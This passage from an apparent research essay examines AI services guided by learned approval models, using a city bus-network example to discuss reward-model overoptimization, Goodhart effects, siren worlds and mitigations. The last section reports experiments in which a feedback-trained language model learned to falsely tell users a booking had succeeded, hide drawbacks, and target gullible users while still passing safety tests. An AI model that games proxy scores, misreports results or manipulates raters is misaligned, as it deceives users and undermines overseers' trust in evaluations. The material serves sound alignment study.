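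Drexler accepts part of this. In the section of his Future of Humanity Institute report on the risks of AI services, he warns that coupled services could develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He asks for engineering studies of how to keep such systems stable and transparent, and for studies of the agents they might become. He also grants that services could be combined into a complete general agent, and that evolution produced powerful agents from lesser systems. But he thinks bad interactions between services will probably be routine, so researchers will have seen many small failures before a large one. This is plausible for failures that people notice, but a service that failed while still satisfying its approval model would look like a success.

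The causal test has practical limits. What counts as a goal depends on which variables the testers choose. If they record evening buses but leave out the score, the method may label evening buses as the goal. The test also requires changing each part of the system in a way the service can adapt to, which is feasible in a traffic simulator but much harder with residents.

### Measuring how strongly it pursues the score

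A service may pursue the score a little or a lot, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. Their starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They compare two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system is pursuing a certain goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, and is otherwise as random as possible. The other assumes that it chooses completely at random. The measure is

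goal-directedness = average log P(choice | pursuing the goal) − average log P(choice | random)

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the averages are −0.50 and −0.69, so the measure is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the measure is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse whose movements don't affect whether it gets the cheese scores zero.

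A city might measure a design service's goal-directedness by having it pick one draft from each of many pairs. The service sees the approval model's scores and a reliable survey of which draft residents prefer. In half of the pairs, chosen at random, the survey favours the draft with the lower score. If the service picks the higher-scoring draft 90 per cent of the time, whatever the survey shows, its goal-directedness towards the score is 0.37. It picks the residents' favourite half the time, so its goal-directedness towards their approval is zero.

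The result depends heavily on which pairs are tested. If the survey and the score disagreed on every pair, the service would pick the residents' favourite only 10 per cent of the time. The measure would be 0.37 for approval as well, because it gives the same value to a system that reliably avoids something as to one that reliably seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign for results worse than random would fix this. If testers instead showed the service only the scores, and the scores were a fair guide to approval, the two goals would predict the same choices, and no number could distinguish a service pursuing high scores from one doing its best for residents.

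MacDermott and colleagues tested a system that had to reach a goal on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares without falling off a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to two, their measure of goal-directedness fell from 37.8 to 21.4 for the best possible policy, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it. For the same reason, a service that nearly always passes a lenient veto might not be pursuing the approval score.

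The measure also describes only what a system does in the conditions under which testers observed it, which is a weakness for judging whether the system would alter opinions. A design service with no way to reach residents scores zero for influencing them, even if it would do so given the chance, so a low score is weak evidence that a system has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that two nearly identical policies can get very different values if they lead to different situations. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text is not useful either, since any fixed policy looks perfectly aimed at its own actions.

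### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 that developers deliberately build agents around predicted approval. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* opens with the worry behind this proposal, which is that if artificial agents pursue their own objectives and are as smart as people, their goals may shape the future as much as ours do. Christiano's alternative is an agent that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

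He expected this to bring most of the benefits of a goal-directed agent while being easier to define and more robust to mistakes. To judge outcomes directly, an overseer would in principle have to evaluate the entire future, whereas people judge individual actions every day. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from reaching that goal. An approval-directed agent allows correction as long as it predicts that the overseer would want it to.

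Rating actions one at a time can also reduce a service's incentive to change people's opinions. Suppose a service must consult residents before it redraws the routes. An honest consultation would get a rating of 80, and the plan that followed would get 60. A slanted leaflet would get 50, but residents who had read it would rate the plan 95. A service that maximizes its total rating chooses the leaflet, because the total is 145 instead of 140. An approval-directed service compares only the ratings of the two immediate actions, 80 and 50, and holds the honest consultation.

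Researchers have returned to this idea for training. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). The method trains a system on a person's judgment of whether each action is generally good, and leaves out rewards that arrive only through later steps. It aims to prevent the system from learning multi-step plans for cheating. The approval is "non-myopic" because the person can still look far ahead when judging an action.

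The main objection is that the agent depends on the overseer's foresight. It won't take a clever action if the overseer can't see why it is useful, and it may take a harmful one if the overseer can't see the harm. Supporters suggest giving the overseer AI assistance, so that the overseer only has to stay slightly ahead of the agent as both improve. That would help, but the assistants would also need to be trustworthy.

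A further objection is that "take the action with the highest predicted rating" is itself a goal, and one that relies on a proxy. An agent that searches through enough actions may find one that the predictor rates too highly, or one whose description misleads the overseer. Defenders answer that the agent follows a prediction and has not been trained to bring about high ratings. This gives it no reason to gather power for the sake of later ratings, but it does not prevent errors in the current choice. Some also argue that a failure here would mostly mean poor performance rather than disaster. That is reasonable when the agent is choosing a bus stop, but less so when its action cannot be undone.

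Of the three questions, the approval-directed agent does well on the one about altering opinions. When a person overrules it, it follows the person only if it predicts that they would approve of its doing so. This usually gives the right result, but it makes obedience depend on an accurate prediction, whereas an external goal holds even when the prediction is wrong.

### Treating a request as evidence

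A service could also avoid serving a bad proxy by not taking any stated goal literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's written reward function as evidence about what she wants. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt paths and to avoid grass. She tests it where there is no lava, so she writes nothing about it. A robot that takes her reward function literally may later drive into lava.

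Their method starts from the assumption that Alice chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the places she had in mind. In simplified form,

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

where β represents how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses this to work backwards to the rewards she might have meant. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava, so her choice gives no evidence between them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states explicitly that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly.

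The robot must also act on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that maximizing the average over possible rewards is the same as using a single average reward, so the uncertainty has no effect on the choice. They therefore had the robot judge each path by the worst reward that remained plausible. The training maps contained only dirt (70 per cent) and grass (30 per cent), but the test maps also included 5 per cent lava. The robot avoided the lava far better than one that took the reward literally, even when its sensors had no category for lava. The task was much harder when a separate program first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

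In the bus example, every network the council had in mind when it wrote its request included evening buses, so the request doesn't show that the council is indifferent to them. Suppose the service assigns a 5 per cent chance that cutting them would be a serious harm, which it values at minus 20 minutes, and otherwise values the cut at 7 minutes saved. Keeping the buses saves 5 minutes. The cut is worth 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 20, or 5.65 minutes, on average, so a service that maximizes the average makes the cut. A service that guards against the worst plausible case keeps the buses or asks the council.

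The same reasoning applies to the approval model's own scores. Developers fitted the model to networks that human planners drew, and many different scoring rules would fit those networks equally well. These rules would give different scores to a network with stops on the hard shoulder of a motorway, so the service should not rely on a high score there. This is perhaps the best use of the method in Drexler's scheme, because it keeps the service from relying on the approval model where nobody has tested it.

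Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution also makes a system miss good options. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold, and a bus service would avoid a new kind of route that residents might love. The researchers think asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. Their method also fails if the true reward is not among the possibilities the robot considers, and they tested only simple rewards that are weighted sums of features.

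A service that treats requests as evidence can also end up ignoring clear instructions. In the earlier illustration, the approval model gave odds of nine to one that the council wanted to keep the last buses, and two explicit instructions to cut them reversed those odds. If the model had given odds of a thousand to one, the same two instructions, which together are a hundred times likelier if the council wants the cut, would leave odds of ten to one for keeping the buses. The service would then disregard both instructions. The council may be mistaken, but the decision is the council's to make. A service built this way needs a separate rule to follow clear instructions, and it can include the model's contrary prediction when it delivers the draft.

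## What happens when a service searches for whatever the model rates highest?

A service that keeps whichever draft the approval model scores highest also selects for drafts that the model overrates. If the model's errors are modest and unrelated to how good a draft is, searching through more drafts still finds better ones, though not as good as their scores suggest. If a few errors are enormous, or the errors are largest on poor drafts, searching through more drafts eventually returns ones that are no better than average, or worse.

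### Choosing the best of a hundred drafts

Suppose each draft of the bus network has a true worth V, meaning how much residents would approve of it if they understood it. The model's score is that worth plus an error X:

score = V + X

Suppose the average draft is worth zero. Suppose also that a draft's worth V and the model's error X are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other, and that both are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41.

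The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning draft scores about 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.5. V and X have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each supplies half of it. The winner's expected worth is therefore about 1.8. More generally,

expected worth = score × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

| Drafts searched | Winner's score | Winner's worth |
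|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A council that believed the score of 3.5 would be disappointed, an effect that decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Its draft would still be better than about 96 per cent of the others. Searching more drafts brings quickly diminishing returns, since going from 100 drafts to a million raises the chosen draft's worth slightly less than going from one to 100.

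Halving every score would give the council an unbiased forecast, but the same draft would win. The correction changes the order only if the model is more accurate on some drafts than on others. Suppose a conventional network scores 2 and the model's error on such networks has a variance of 0.25. Its expected worth is 2 × 1/1.25, or 1.6. A strange network scores 3, but the error variance for strange networks is 4, so its expected worth is 3 × 1/5, or 0.6. A service that picks the highest score would choose the strange network, even though its expected worth is lower.

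### When a few errors are enormous

A normal distribution almost never produces a value ten standard deviations from the mean. Heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of financial returns, produce extreme values far more often. Suppose the approval model makes its usual errors on most drafts, but on one in a thousand its errors have a standard deviation of 100. Half of these large errors are negative and do no harm here, because the service never picks those drafts. The other half put a draft at the top of the list regardless of its quality.

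| Drafts searched | Winner's worth, normal errors | Winner's worth, one draft in 1,000 misread |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4,000 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.03 |

With 100 drafts, the chance that a misread draft scores highest is only about 5 per cent. With 4,000 it is about 85 per cent, and with 100,000 the winner has a score of about 250 and is no better than a draft picked at random. In this example, a much larger search would eventually bring some benefit again, because the errors on misread drafts are still normally distributed, though with a very wide spread. If the errors had a truly heavy tail, a larger search would never restore the benefit.

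Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their setup, the service accepts only drafts that score above a threshold, and raising the threshold has much the same effect as searching more drafts. If error and worth are independent, and error has a sufficiently heavier tail than worth, the expected worth of an accepted draft falls back to the average as the threshold rises without limit. A very high score requires either great worth or a large error, and large errors are much more common, so nearly all the accepted drafts have one. Because error is independent of worth, these drafts are of average worth.

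They also proved the opposite for light-tailed errors. If the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t grows, and worth has no upper limit, expected worth rises without limit too. So how often the model is extremely wrong matters more than the size of its typical error.

Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, and the one ambiguous case was consistent with light tails. They also used an optimization method to search for texts with extreme scores, and the scores it found were not very high. These results are reassuring for those two models, but there were more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so the tests could not rule out extreme errors on some of them.

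### Replacing people with a gold model

Under both of these theorems, searching harder never makes things worse than not searching at all. Experiments are less reassuring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

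They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, as in the bus example. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to raise the proxy's score. To measure how hard each method pushed, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the resulting distribution of answers is from the original one. For best-of-n it is

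KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is about 3.6 for n = 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In both cases the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 when the service chose among about 150 drafts and drop to 0.75 with about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still worked when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

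Larger proxies were more robust. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β became smaller as the proxies grew. If a larger proxy lowered β from 0.25 to 0.2 in the illustration, the peak would rise to 1.25 and move to about 1,400 drafts. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

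A language model with 6 billion parameters, used to write the answers, gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. So a more capable design service would not necessarily overoptimize sooner, though two model sizes are weak evidence for that.

Independent, normally distributed errors would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's, as in the bus example, but they wouldn't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues agree that the error probably depends on quality. Similarly, an approval model trained on ordinary bus disputes might learn that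 residents like more stops, and then give a high score to a network whose buses stop every fifty metres.

The gold model is itself a proxy for people, who can prefer answers that only look good, and the experiment leaves out this important second mismatch. The researchers also thought their systems were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned against extrapolating the results to systems that could.

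The same curve appears in direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on human preferences without first building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. Merging the approval model into the service would therefore not remove the problem, and developers would lose the component they can inspect.

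### Measurements since 2025

The largest recent test, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It measured how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons the proxy learned from, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy chose among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels had no noise, and about 95 per cent when a third of them were wrong. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well.

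Either way, growth is slow. Multiplying the comparisons by 500 raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

The theory behind the formula also says how hard it makes sense to search. In an idealized version where answers have independent, normally distributed worth, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of worth, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Suppose a city has 5,000 comparisons of bus networks, all relevant. They involve at most 10,000 different drafts, and the limit is close to what a perfect judge would gain by picking the best of 10,000. Searching ten million adds nothing except opportunities for error. Real approval models generalize from one draft to another, which this version mostly ignores, so the exact number means little. But the advice to increase the search only in step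 with the logarithm of the data seems sound.

A proxy's own scores are a poor basis for choosing between proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on 1,000 prompts, using each to pick the answer it scored highest from up to 405 per prompt. The standard model gave its picks higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's picks lowest. A supplier could easily present the standard model's scores to a council as evidence of quality.

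Language models that judge other systems' work have the same weakness. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimizer favours the cases on which the judge and people disagree, because those are where it can most easily raise its score. The paper describes six rounds of calibrating a judge of code quality against expert labels for 54 software repositories. Four rounds of stricter definitions and added checks did not raise agreement above a ceiling. In the sixth, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and agreement reached 51.9 per cent, up from 46.3 per cent at the start.

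### What testing the model separately can guarantee

Drexler is right that an approval model tested separately has no incentive to deceive its testers. But it can pass an honest test and still fail once a service searches for the options the model rates highest.

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They define "regret" as the gap between the best available result and the one the optimized system gets. They prove that if the test data cover every possible case, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic distributions of test data on which a model can have that error and still lead to high regret. Penalties that keep the system close to its original behaviour don't remove the problem in general.

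Suppose a service searches for the bus network that an approval model scores highest. Ordinary networks are worth 0.5 to residents and make up nearly all the test data. Good networks are worth 0.8 and make up one in a hundred. Networks with stops on the hard shoulder of a motorway are worth 0 and make up one in ten thousand. The model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the third a score of 1, so its average error on the test data is only 0.0001. The service will choose the third kind every time, and residents will get a network worth 0 instead of one worth 0.8.

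To make this mistake, the model has to overrate the hard shoulder by at least 0.8. If one network in 10,000 includes the hard shoulder, this adds at least 0.00008 to the model's average error, so a measured error below 0.00008 would rule the mistake out. If only one network in a million included it, the error would have to be a hundred times smaller. If the test data were spread evenly over the 4 × 10²⁸ combinations for sixty routes, the error would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. In practice, even at one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 networks would have a 90 per cent chance of not including the hard shoulder.

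The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a model can test well and still be disastrous, but not how often that happens. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out data are about equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data. So ordinary tests may well help developers choose between similar models, even if they can't guarantee that any one model is safe to optimize against.

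Knowing that the errors average out does not help much either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which worth is normally distributed with a variance of 1. For drafts with a worth between −1 and 1, the model's error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The model scores all other drafts, including the best and worst, exactly right, so it is unbiased at every level of worth. But about one draft in 800 is a mediocre one that scores above 6, while only one in a billion has a worth above 6. As the threshold for acceptance rises, the expected worth of the accepted drafts goes to zero.

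Knowing the most a proxy can overrate any output may not show how optimizing for that proxy will affect the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a model small enough to calculate exactly, with two proxies that each overrate outputs by at most 0.9. The average true reward is about 0.31 before optimization. The first proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, and optimizing for it raises the true reward to 0.67 before it drops to 0.40. The second overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward declines from the start. Under one restricted method of optimization, the true reward ends at 0.60 with the first proxy. With the second, it ends at about 0.04, although the proxy's score is 0.87.

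Testing is much more useful when the search is limited. When a service picks the highest-rated of n drafts, it is at most n times as likely to output any particular draft as it would be if it wrote only one, because each attempt has the same chance of producing that draft. If the test drafts come from the same service, the average size of the error on chosen drafts is therefore at most n times the average in the test. If the test average is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error when choosing among five drafts is at most 0.1. For 4,000 drafts the limit is 80, which guarantees nothing because the error can't exceed 1.

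Developers can also test the model on the drafts the search selects, by running the service and asking residents about its choices. *Whether or Where?* (2026) takes a related approach and studies how well a proxy's ranking matches true quality within a fixed pool of candidates. In a pool of bus drafts, a model could rank the bottom 3,900 almost perfectly and the top 100 at random, and its overall accuracy would still look excellent. Drexler's contest to fool the model would add some of the rare cases that ordinary test data lack, but only those that someone thinks of.

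### Siren worlds

Even if the approval model correctly predicts people's judgement of any plan, a search for the highest-rated plan could end badly, because people can misjudge plans. Stuart Armstrong made this argument in 2014 with a thought experiment. A superintelligent AI is secretly malicious, but people allow it only to design possible future worlds and submit them for inspection. It designs what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks irresistible to inspectors but hides terrible suffering in the details. The AI has plenty of room to hide things because a whole world is far more complicated than any set of questions people could ask about it.

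He then took the AI away. If such a world can exist, an unlimited search through all possible worlds for the one that best passes inspection could find it, even if nobody designed it to deceive.

Armstrong thought "marketing worlds", the worlds that do best at *seeming* good, were a further danger. They hide no deliberate evil, but effort that goes into appearances is not available for anything else. Happy people don't spend all day announcing that they are happy, so an inspector may rate a world of puppets that do above a world of happy people. In the bus example, a marketing network might have handsome shelters, a perfect app and a simple map, all paid for by running fewer buses. Adding a second check before the inspection doesn't solve this, because the search then finds whatever passes both.

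His remedy was to search less. One version picks at random among all the worlds people would judge good enough, since siren and marketing worlds are probably rare in that larger group. Another version restricts the options. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions allow only about 33 million futures, far fewer than the city's sixty bus routes alone allow. A marketing world is unlikely to be among so few, provided that nothing in those futures is itself optimizing for the inspectors' approval.

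One critic accepted that the world people rate highest may not be the best one, but asked why it should be worse than a random world with a lower rating. If the rating is the best available estimate of how good a world is, the critic argued, the top-rated world should still be the best choice. Armstrong answered that resources spent on the measure usually leave less for the thing being measured, much as a world with the most bananas is likely to have no apples.

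Both can be right, depending on the errors. If the errors are independent and normal, the critic is correct that the highest score is always the best bet. If they are heavy-tailed, the top-rated draft is no better than average. It is worse than average, as Armstrong expects, only if high scores tend to go with lower worth, and the falling gold scores in the experiments suggest that this does happen. Another critic found it alarming to deal with a wrong goal by pursuing it less effectively. That solution is unattractive but reasonable for a council that can't specify the right goal and needs a network by spring.

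### Pursuing the evaluation

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that developers should not build agents that optimize a grader's evaluations. Many designs pair an actor that proposes plans with a grader that evaluates them, and train the actor to get the highest possible grade. Turner's example is a system meant to make diamonds, with a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. If the training succeeds perfectly, the actor pursues high estimates. It would then choose a plan that tricks the grader into estimating a trillion diamonds over one that really makes a million. To prevent this, the grader would have to be right about every plan the actor could find, and a more capable actor can find more plans.

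Turner instead preferred an agent that pursues diamonds and uses evaluations only as information about how to get them. Someone who wants to have fun on holiday won't choose a plan they expect to fool them into predicting fun, although someone who only wanted to predict fun would. A bus service built like Turner's agent would treat a suspiciously high score as a reason to check the draft.

Several people replied that this moves the difficulty elsewhere, because developers who try to give an agent the right values may also get them slightly wrong, and a capable agent would then act on the wrong values. They argued for comparing the size of that error with the size of the grader's. Turner's side answered that an agent that really values diamonds pursues them, while an actor trained perfectly to want high grades doesn't, even if the grader is accurate.

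Another reply was that an agent with its own values still has to evaluate plans and can make mistakes, so searching through many plans could exploit its errors just as it exploits a grader's. A comment on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* partly answers this by arguing that an agent has good reason to avoid an exhaustive search if it can foresee that the search will return a plan that fools its own evaluation. This requires the agent to want the real outcome, which developers cannot reliably ensure, and training a service on approval scores would reintroduce the grader.

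Some critics also doubted that real agents search through all possible plans. A realistic agent might think of two or three and pick the best. Considering so few plans helps only if the process that suggested them wasn't already selecting for high grades.

Turner's argument is strongest when a service tries only to raise predicted approval. It is much weaker when the model gives warnings on finished drafts, or when a council has asked a service for shorter journeys and the service consults the model about a few drafts.

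### Limits on search

The simplest way to limit the search is to examine fewer drafts. In the bus illustration, choosing the best of 100 instead of 4,000 loses 0.8 of worth if all the errors are normally distributed, but gains 1.3 if the model misreads one draft in a thousand. The council has to choose without knowing which case it is in. Ideally it would stop where true worth peaks, but to find that point it needs people's judgements of drafts from searches of different sizes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies softer versions of best-of-n, including one that picks among the n candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, and another that draws the number of candidates at random.

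A *quantilizer*, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, picks at random from the highest-rated fraction of ordinary options. For example, a service could generate 4,000 drafts much as a human planner would, then pick one at random from the 40 with the highest scores.

| Method | Worth, normal errors | Worth, one draft in 1,000 misread |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4,000 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
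| Best of 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Random choice from the top 1 per cent | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Choosing at random from the top 1 per cent makes any kind of draft at most a hundred times as likely as it is among ordinary drafts. If one ordinary draft in ten thousand is dangerous, the risk is at most one in a hundred. That might be acceptable for a bus timetable but not for an irreversible decision, and a service that makes such a choice every month takes the risk twelve times a year. A quantilizer also needs a source of ordinary drafts that is mostly safe, and it will rarely find an excellent bus network that no planner would have thought of. Choosing at random does not give protection by itself. Kwa and colleagues note that their threshold model could describe a system that takes random acceptable actions, and with heavy-tailed errors its results still fall to average when the threshold is very high.

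Developers who train language models commonly subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty discourages unusual answers, which the reward model is most likely to misjudge. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, however, it had the same effect as stopping the training early. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

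Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one draft in a million has a score that is 10,000 too high. A service that raises the frequency of such drafts to one in a thousand adds 10 to its average score at a KL divergence of only 0.006, whereas ordinary selection would need a KL divergence of 25 for the same gain. The service therefore does best by behaving normally 999 times in a thousand and producing a hugely overrated draft once. When Kwa and colleagues searched a real reward model, they found no scores this extreme. Using the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Even when such a penalty works, it keeps a service that plans bus networks close to past networks, including whatever was unfair about them.

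An ensemble uses several approval models and takes their average or their lowest score. If four models had independent errors, averaging them would raise the worth of the top-rated draft out of 100 from 1.8 to 2.2. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would rise only to about 1.84. AI models make correlated errors when they predict everyday social norms, and Gao and colleagues also expected substantial correlation between reward models. Taking the lowest score protects well against misreadings that only one model makes, but poorly against a mistake that all the models learned from the same newspapers. It also tends to reject original drafts, since the models disagree most about these. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimization.

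Developers can also collect new human judgements while they optimize. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times along the way adds βd log k to the final gold score, if the reinforcement learning curve holds and its coefficients stay constant. With a β of 0.25 and a d of 3, four rounds would add about 1.0. Each round takes human attention, and the benefit can't continue indefinitely as the rounds get shorter. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the economists' term "rent" for the part of a proxy's score that true quality doesn't support, and proposes frequent audits that use the gold model to detect rent and penalize it.

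In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler suggests a different kind of limit for strategic advice. Because people's preferences are uncertain, a service could use Pareto criteria, which discard an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. This leaves the trade-off to the council, as it does to the military commanders in his example. But it doesn't remove overrated drafts, because the draft with the highest approval score always survives.

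Audits can catch some of these faults. In the illustration with 4,000 drafts and occasional misreadings, 85 per cent of winners are misread drafts, so a committee that read three winners from separate searches would almost certainly find at least one. With the quantilizer, only about 5 per cent of winners are misread, and the committee would have to read 59 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Reading catches only faults the reader can see, such as stops on a motorway. It would miss a network that residents would regret only after using it for a year.

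## Can the system change the approval it is meant to predict?

A service that consults an approval model can raise its scores without drawing better plans. It can present a plan in a way that earns higher ratings, change what people want, or affect the data that developers use to retrain the model. Whether the service's goal is external depends on three questions, one of which is whether it would gain from doing these things. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the gain, and each depends on conditions that a city would have to check.

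### Three routes to a higher score

Presentation changes only what people hear about a plan. For example, a summary might mention that fares will fall by 5 per cent on average but leave out that short trips will cost more.

Changing what people want usually takes longer. For example, residents might stop asking for evening buses after a few years without them, and their answers to a survey would still be honest and well informed. A persuasive leaflet might have a similar effect in a month.

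The data can change even if nobody's opinion does. Say the operator surveys passengers on board and finds 600 of 1,000 satisfied. The service then withdraws a route used by 200 of the dissatisfied passengers, who stop taking the bus. In the next survey, 600 of 800 passengers are satisfied, so satisfaction has risen from 60 to 75 per cent. If developers retrain the model on these surveys, they teach it to predict that residents like this kind of cut.

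A service can do these things without intending to, because developers who keep whichever version scores best will tend to keep versions that happen to do them.

### A frozen model or an updated one

Developers could freeze the approval model. Neither leaflets that the service sends out next year nor a skewed survey could then raise the model's scores, so freezing mostly blocks two of the three routes. But the model still gives higher scores to flattering descriptions, and it goes out of date. If the town's factory closes and a hospital opens, a frozen model will keep predicting anger about any change to the buses at the factory's old shift times. A model retrained every year would reflect the hospital's opening, but it would also reflect any changes the service had caused in residents' opinions.

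Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this dilemma as a choice between two objectives. A person's ratings depend on their state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI system can affect:

real-time objective = Σ rating of step t by the person as they are at step t

initial objective = Σ rating of step t by the person as they were at the start

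In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. At first he rates them −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates them 100. His ratings total 100 after three steps and keep growing. A system with the real-time objective therefore converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because these systems count clicks that reflect users' preferences at the time of each click.

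Under the initial objective, the system does not steer Bob towards conspiracy theories, provided it measured his preferences before he became a conspiracy theorist. If it measured them afterwards, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, and that keeps encouraging those patterns when he might have started to question them.

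Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each either led to influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Part of the difficulty is that good and bad influence can produce the same ratings. Conspiracy theories could be rated the same way as a bus lane that residents resent when it opens and are glad of a year later. Most people would want the system to go ahead with the bus lane, but a formula that uses only the ratings can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

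### What training on user feedback does

Experiments provide evidence that systems learn to influence the people who rate them, although the strongest evidence comes from simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, talk to users played by other language models. These users gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle.

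In one setting, the model tried to book a flight with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the weather made New York a poor choice. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead had a good time and then rated the model more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The lie about the booking misrepresented the result to the user, while the advice on smoking changed the user who gave the later ratings.

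In a third setting, users wanted support for things like violence or drug use. The researchers made some users gullible and dependent on the chatbot and the rest independent-minded, and included hints of this in each user's background. Even when only 2 per cent were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. A city would find this hard to detect, because a panel of 50 residents chosen at random would have a 36 per cent chance of including nobody from a group that small.

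The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training improved the test results but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

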